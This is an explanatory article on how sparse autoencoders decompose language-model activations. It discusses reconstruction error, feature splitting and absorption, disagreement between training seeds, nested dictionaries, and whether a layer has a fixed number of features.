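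The floor also depends on how many latents the researcher allows to be active at once. In the formula for GPT-4, it is 0.20 when 32 may be active and 0.18 when 128 may be, although the model is the same. The floor cannot hold for every dictionary size. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with only one latent active at a time, by having a separate latent for every possible activation. Researchers would learn nothing about the model's features from such a dictionary. A fitted floor therefore describes how the method behaves over the sizes tested and somewhat beyond them.

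Some of the error may come from an unstructured component of the activations, like random noise, rather than from features that are active on a few tokens each. No short list of directions describes such a component well. Gao and colleagues tested this with random data of the same dimension as GPT-2 small's activations. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the error on the random data by about 3%, compared with 16% on the real activations. A mixture of structured and random parts would therefore produce a curve that falls quickly at first and then almost levels off, as the measured curves do. Curved features could also add to the error, since a few straight directions can only approximate them.

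Engels and co-workers tested how well a linear formula could predict the reconstruction error from the original activation vector. Depending on the dictionary, the formula accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in each entry of the error vector, averaged across entries, and 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. With the number of active latents fixed, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. Tokens that a small dictionary reconstructed badly also tended to be reconstructed badly by a large one.

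Missing features could explain some of the predictable part of the error. If the dictionary lacks a feature's direction, a linear function of the activation can still recover how much of that feature is present. But the error can be predictable even when no features are missing. Suppose an autoencoder finds every feature but underestimates each amount by 10%. The reconstruction of an activation x is then 0.9x, and the error is 0.1x, which a linear formula predicts perfectly. The sparsity penalty in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries is known to cause underestimates of this kind, which Templeton and colleagues thought did significant harm.

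The unpredictable part is no easier to interpret. Engels and co-workers fitted new dictionaries to each part separately. These dictionaries left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the unpredictable part, so neither part breaks down neatly into further directions.

The measured effect of this error on the model's predictions depends heavily on the comparison used. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in a layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16 million latents. The altered model recovered 98.2% of the predictive performance that GPT-4 loses when that layer's activations are all set to zero. Even poor reconstructions score well on this measure, because setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive. By a stricter comparison, the altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

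The cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model also failed to capture much of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues traced influence from the input tokens through the transcoder's latents to the output, and 39% of it, weighted by strength, passed through reconstruction errors at some point. With separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of latents, the figure was 63%. Part of the improvement may come from the cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer chances to pass through an error.

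## Does a model have a fixed number of features?

Reconstruction error can't settle how many features a layer has, so another approach is to follow individual latents as the dictionary grows. If a layer has a fixed set of features, a larger dictionary should add the missing ones and leave the rest unchanged. But latents also split, merge and stop activating on inputs they used to respond to, and researchers disagree about whether a fixed set of features underlies these changes.

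### One base64 latent becomes three

In their dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64-encoded data, which seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three for base64, which together covered about the same text as the single latent had, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They called this feature splitting.

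One of the three latents responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. Both predicted much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave further digits much lower scores. The team traced this to the tokenizer, which merges two neighbouring digits into one token. The token after a single-digit token will therefore not be a digit, even in a random string.

The third latent at first seemed to follow no rule. Then the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded the texts that most activated each of the three latents, and only the third latent's texts contained stretches that decoded to ordinary characters. Nobody had thought to check whether the model distinguished base64 that encodes readable text from other base64, but it did.

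Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would find. Features that affect the output in similar ways would have similar directions. For example, several features for a full stop, each in a different kind of text, would all predict a space and a capital letter. A small dictionary has too few latents to represent each one separately, so it learns one direction that roughly covers the group. If this is right, a small dictionary is a usable summary of the full set, and getting its size exactly right is less important.

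The team also had doubts about the conjecture. When they followed latents for technical writing through several dictionaries, the latents merged as well as split, so the pattern was more complicated than a tree. They also noted that if some features are curves or surfaces, there may be no unique finite list of directions that describes them, which might be why the splitting continues. In that case, they wrote, the question of the "correct number of features" may not be well-posed.

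### Latents made of other latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of an ideal set more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by examining whether any dictionary is complete and whether its latents are indivisible.

For the first question, they used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. An improvement means the latent added new information, while a worse reconstruction means the smaller dictionary already contained that information, which is now included twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768,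 including one for the phrase "make sure". So about 43% of the larger dictionary was new, and the rest mostly reworked what the smaller one contained.

This result is compatible with a fixed set of features, since a small dictionary would be incomplete. The second experiment is harder to reconcile with one. The researchers took the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary and trained another sparse autoencoder to reconstruct those directions instead of activation vectors. The new autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four per direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The direction for rugby broke down into sports, words starting with R, and Ireland, among others. These components closely resembled the latents of a similarly small dictionary trained on the activations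 themselves. The narrow latents of the large dictionary therefore look like compounds of the broader latents in a small one.

To check that the breakdowns made sense, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. However, being able to break a direction into parts does not show that the model builds it from those parts. The components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. A model could also have a separate Einstein feature whose direction is close to those for science and Germany. The small autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained similarly gave overlapping directions to words that occur together.

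### The same data and a different seed

A dictionary trained twice on the same data can learn different latents each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for an MLP block of the small model Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the directions that read the activations and once using the directions that rebuild them. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents, and two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

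The layer may have a fixed set of features that is larger than the dictionary, with each training run finding a different sample. The overlap between two runs could then be used to estimate the size of the full set, just as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many of the fish caught one day are caught again the next. If every feature were equally likely to be found, an overlap of 42% would imply 32,768 ÷ 0.42, or about 78,000 features.

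The other results from Paulo and Belrose rule out this simple version. They trained nine dictionaries, and about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature were equally likely to be found, the chance of one being absent from all eight would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. Larger dictionaries should also overlap more if they sample the same pool, but they overlapped less. The model could still have a fixed set of features, but only if some are found almost every time and a very long list of others hardly ever. Paulo and Belrose did find that the most rarely active latents tended to be unshared, although some unshared latents were active often. But the results would look much the same if training picked the rarer directions arbitrarily.

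Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, where guessing would give about 0.5. Its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. But on average, latents that recurred in more dictionaries had better descriptions.

The overlap between dictionaries also depends on how researchers train them. The dictionaries in the main experiment kept only the k largest activations on each token. Dictionaries with a sparsity penalty shared more latents, and earlier studies of small ones for GPT-2 had found over 90% in common. Longer training increased the overlap too. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the overall geometry of two dictionaries for Pythia-70m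 with different seeds. The average similarity was 0.376, on a scale where a dictionary compared with itself scores 1.

### When "short" no longer starts with S

A latent can also change its meaning because another latent now represents part of what it used to represent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B in which one latent was active on tokens starting with S but inactive on the token "short", although the model can spell that word. A second latent responded to "short" in its various forms. The second latent's direction had a small component along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the second latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

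Removing the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", but removing the latent had little effect if the researchers first took out its "starts with S" component. They called this absorption, because the narrow latent had absorbed the general feature for that word.

A small calculation shows why training favours it. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The token "short" gives the activation vector u + v, and every other S word gives u. Suppose that 5% of tokens are "short" and 20% are other S words. Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both vectors perfectly:

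- In the first, one latent rebuilds u and the other rebuilds v. On "short" both are active at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty counts a total of 2. On other S words it counts 1. The average over all tokens is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30.
- In the second, the "short" latent rebuilds u + v, which has length √2. The general latent reads along u − v, so on "short" its reading is (u − v) · (u + v) = 1 − 1 = 0. The total on "short" is therefore 1.41, and the average is 0.05 × 1.41 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.27.

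The second dictionary has the lower penalty, although its general latent now means "starts with S, unless the word is short". Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases from none to complete. Their version of the penalty ignores the lengths of the directions, which makes the advantage of absorption slightly larger.

Both dictionaries in the example have two latents, so counting latents would not reveal the problem. Someone who checked the general latent against a list of S words might conclude that the model has no clean feature for the letter. Absorption occurred in all of the several hundred language-model dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested, and it became more common as the dictionaries got wider or sparser. They distinguish it from harmless splitting, as when one latent responds to words starting with a capital L and another to words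 starting with a lowercase l. Those two latents are easy to recognise and recombine.

Errors also occur without a sparsity penalty. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that autoencoders trained only to minimise reconstruction error generally do not recover the true features unless those are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are active at strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, which gives the activation vector (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder with exactly the right directions outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This reconstructs the vector perfectly, but the strongest feature appears weak and the third appears inactive. The proof shows that even a perfect reconstruction can give the wrong number of active features. It doesn't explain why latents merge, because it only covers strengths that shrink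 or disappear.

### Evidence for a common set

Some dictionaries agree more than these results suggest. Bricken and colleagues matched each of the 4,096 latents in one dictionary to the latent with the most similar activity in the dictionary for their second transformer. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

Slightly over half the latents had a match above 0.7, more than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for two dictionaries of a single model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Bricken and colleagues compared the latents' activity rather than their directions, let several latents share one match, and used a much smaller dictionary with a sparsity penalty.

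They also found that a measured disagreement can be trivial. One pair of latents responded to an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activity had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the scores of possible next tokens were negatively correlated. The only token that either latent strongly promoted was the full stop that comes next in the citation. The other effects were small changes to the scores of implausible tokens, and these seem to be interference.

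Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the most complete defence of a fixed set. They assume that every activation vector is an exact weighted sum of at most K features out of a total of M, and that the features' directions are spread out enough for the weights to be recovered. They prove that no other dictionary of this kind can describe all the vectors with fewer than K latents active at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M latents would need at least 2K of them active on some input. If the assumptions hold, M is a property of the layer rather than the researcher's choice.

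The proof also requires that every combination of K features can occur, in freely varying amounts. The example of a hundred colours and a hundred shapes shows why. A dictionary with one latent per combination has 10,000 latents and uses only one at a time, while a dictionary of colours and shapes has 200 and uses two. The latent for red cubes has a single direction, so it can reproduce only one ratio of red to cube. If the ratio varies from image to image, the dictionary of combinations fails, and the theorem supports the dictionary of 200. If the ratio never changes, the condition isn't met and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either dictionary. The condition also fails whenever one feature implies another, for example when "short" implies "starts with S".

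Real dictionaries are much smaller than M and only approximate the activations. For these, Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of m latents finds every feature whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. As a dictionary grows, it should therefore keep the features it has and add rarer ones. But the guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of features grows only as the square root of m, which is 362 for a dictionary of 131,072. If the frequency is proportional to 1/i, as in Zipf's law, the theorem may guarantee nothing, because the combined frequency of the rarer features can exceed that of even the most common one. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

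The team tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a computer can compare texts. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 directions, on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, by the same cut-off of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which the data vary most, the overlap was never above 15%.

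General latents that had split also came back. In one of the two models, the researchers found the latent that best matched "starts with a" in each dictionary and recorded how often it was active on words with particular first two letters:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

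In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed part of the general direction. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the small dictionaries use as many active latents per text as the largest one. This suggests that absorption results partly from allowing too few latents to be active. It may also explain why Chanin and colleagues, whose dictionaries had at most about 65,000 latents, saw absorption get worse as dictionaries grew.

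Peng and colleagues also explain how two dictionaries can agree about features and still have different directions. Suppose that "short" never occurs without "starts with S", and that their amounts are s for the general feature and r for the narrow one. For any positive number t,

su + rv = (s + tr)u + r(v − tu).

The right-hand side replaces v with a different direction, but each latent is active on exactly the same tokens as before, and the two directions still lie in the same plane. With t = 1.2, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.64, so a comparison with a cut-off of 0.7 would count them as different. A comparison of the planes, or of the tokens on which the latents are active, would find no difference. Nobody has shown how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from replacements like this one.

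These experiments don't establish the total number of features. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 stable directions, which is a lower limit on a common core and gives little information about the rarer features. When Peng and colleagues compared the two embedding models using dictionaries of 131,072 latents, about 11,000, or 8%, matched at a correlation of 0.7. They also haven't yet tested the theory on the internal activations of a model that predicts text, where Paulo and Belrose found their disagreements.

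### Keeping general and narrow latents together

Researchers can preserve general latents by changing the training instead of relying on size. A nested dictionary, usually called a Matryoshka autoencoder after the Russian dolls, is trained to reconstruct the activations several times, once with a small group of latents, again with a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary.

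This discourages absorption. Suppose that "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is not. If the general latent is inactive on "short", the first group reconstructs u + v as zero, with a squared error of 2. If it is active, the squared error is 1. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by (2 − 1.41)λ = 0.59λ, where λ is the constant that sets the penalty's weight. When the two reconstructions count equally, complete absorption lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

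Shi and colleagues compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven types and reported that increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption for every type except the nested one. Nested dictionaries also came first on five of the eight measures.

The nested design builds in the assumption that features form a hierarchy. In one of the artificial datasets that Korznikov and colleagues made, all the features were equally common and none was more general than another. An ordinary dictionary that kept the largest activations recovered 99.9% of the directions, and a nested one recovered 0.03%. A nested dictionary can find a hierarchy if there is one, but its success on text is not independent evidence that the model's features form one.

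### Choosing the shortest description

If different dictionaries are all acceptable, one could choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the activations. To send someone a large set of activation vectors, you would send the dictionary once, then send each vector's active latents, their amounts, and a correction for the remaining error. A larger dictionary takes more bits to send but can reduce the bits needed for the vectors, so the total might be smallest at some particular size.

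Bricken and colleagues tried a measure of this kind early in their work and abandoned it. The total did not generally correlate with sparsity or with how interpretable the latents seemed. Dictionaries with hundreds of latents active per token and low error could have a smaller total than sparser ones with higher error.

As a rough example, in a layer of 512 neurons, halving the typical error in every entry saves one bit per entry, or 512 bits per token. Naming one more active latent out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, and recording how active it is takes another eight. Twenty-five extra active latents take 500 bits, so they save bits overall if they halve the error, even if nobody can interpret them.

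Even for the same layer, which dictionary gives the shortest description also depends on how much data there is to describe. In the example of a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, suppose both dictionaries reproduce the vectors equally well. Naming a colour and a shape takes 13.3 bits, and so does naming one of the 10,000 combinations. The dictionary of combinations needs one amount per vector instead of two, which saves eight bits per vector, but it has 9,800 more directions to describe. In a layer of width 4,096 with 16 bits per entry, these take about 640 million bits. The 200 latents therefore give the shorter description for up to about 80 million vectors, and the 10,000 give the shorter one beyond that.

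A method that splits up a model's weights instead of its activations comes closer to giving a stable number. In a 2026 study that Shi and colleagues review, Bushnaq and co-workers decomposed a four-layer language model into simple components, each inside a single weight matrix. They varied the number of available components from about 19,000 to 156,000, and roughly 6,500 to 7,000 remained in use each time. Transcoders for the same model used more latents whenever more were available.

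This is probably because the method must be able to remove any combination of the components it marks as unimportant on an input without changing the output. If part of a very narrow component were left in, it would distort the output in other contexts, so splitting components makes this requirement harder to meet. The trained decomposition doesn't fully meet it, since a deliberate search found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. The figure of 7,000 is also not the number of features, because the components are pieces of weights and one operation may need several of them.

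Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever works best for the task, rather than following a universal rule for size. They leave open whether some other method could find a definitive set of features.

### Several questions about capacity

Part of the difficulty is that "how many features" can refer to several quantities. Shi and colleagues list seven that researchers have discussed under the name of capacity, and they stress that counts of overlapping directions, recoverable values and computable functions answer different questions. The number of latents in a fitted dictionary is different again. Each has an answer only once someone has specified certain things:

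| Question | What one has to specify |
|---|---|
| How many features can the layer represent? | The width and the permitted overlap between directions |
| How many can be read back? | Which features occur together, the type of reader and the permitted error |
| How many can the network compute? | The family of functions, the depth and the precision of the weights |
| How many has a dictionary fitted? | The dictionary's size, its sparsity and its training data |

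One of the seven measures adds up each feature's share of the layer's dimensions, and it cannot exceed the layer's width however many features there are. A feature's share is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others and less if it overlaps with any of them. For directions of length 1, the share is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with every direction, including its own. For five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane, that sum is 2.5, so each has a share of 0.4 and the total is 2. The total shows how a layer divides its space between features and is not a count of them.

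Shi and colleagues also define a measure that does count features. It is the number of overlapping features per dimension that a given type of reader can recover to a given accuracy. In the earlier example of two rare features sharing one dimension, the same layer has a value of 2 for a reader with a ReLU and 0 for a linear reader that must explain more than half of each feature's variance.
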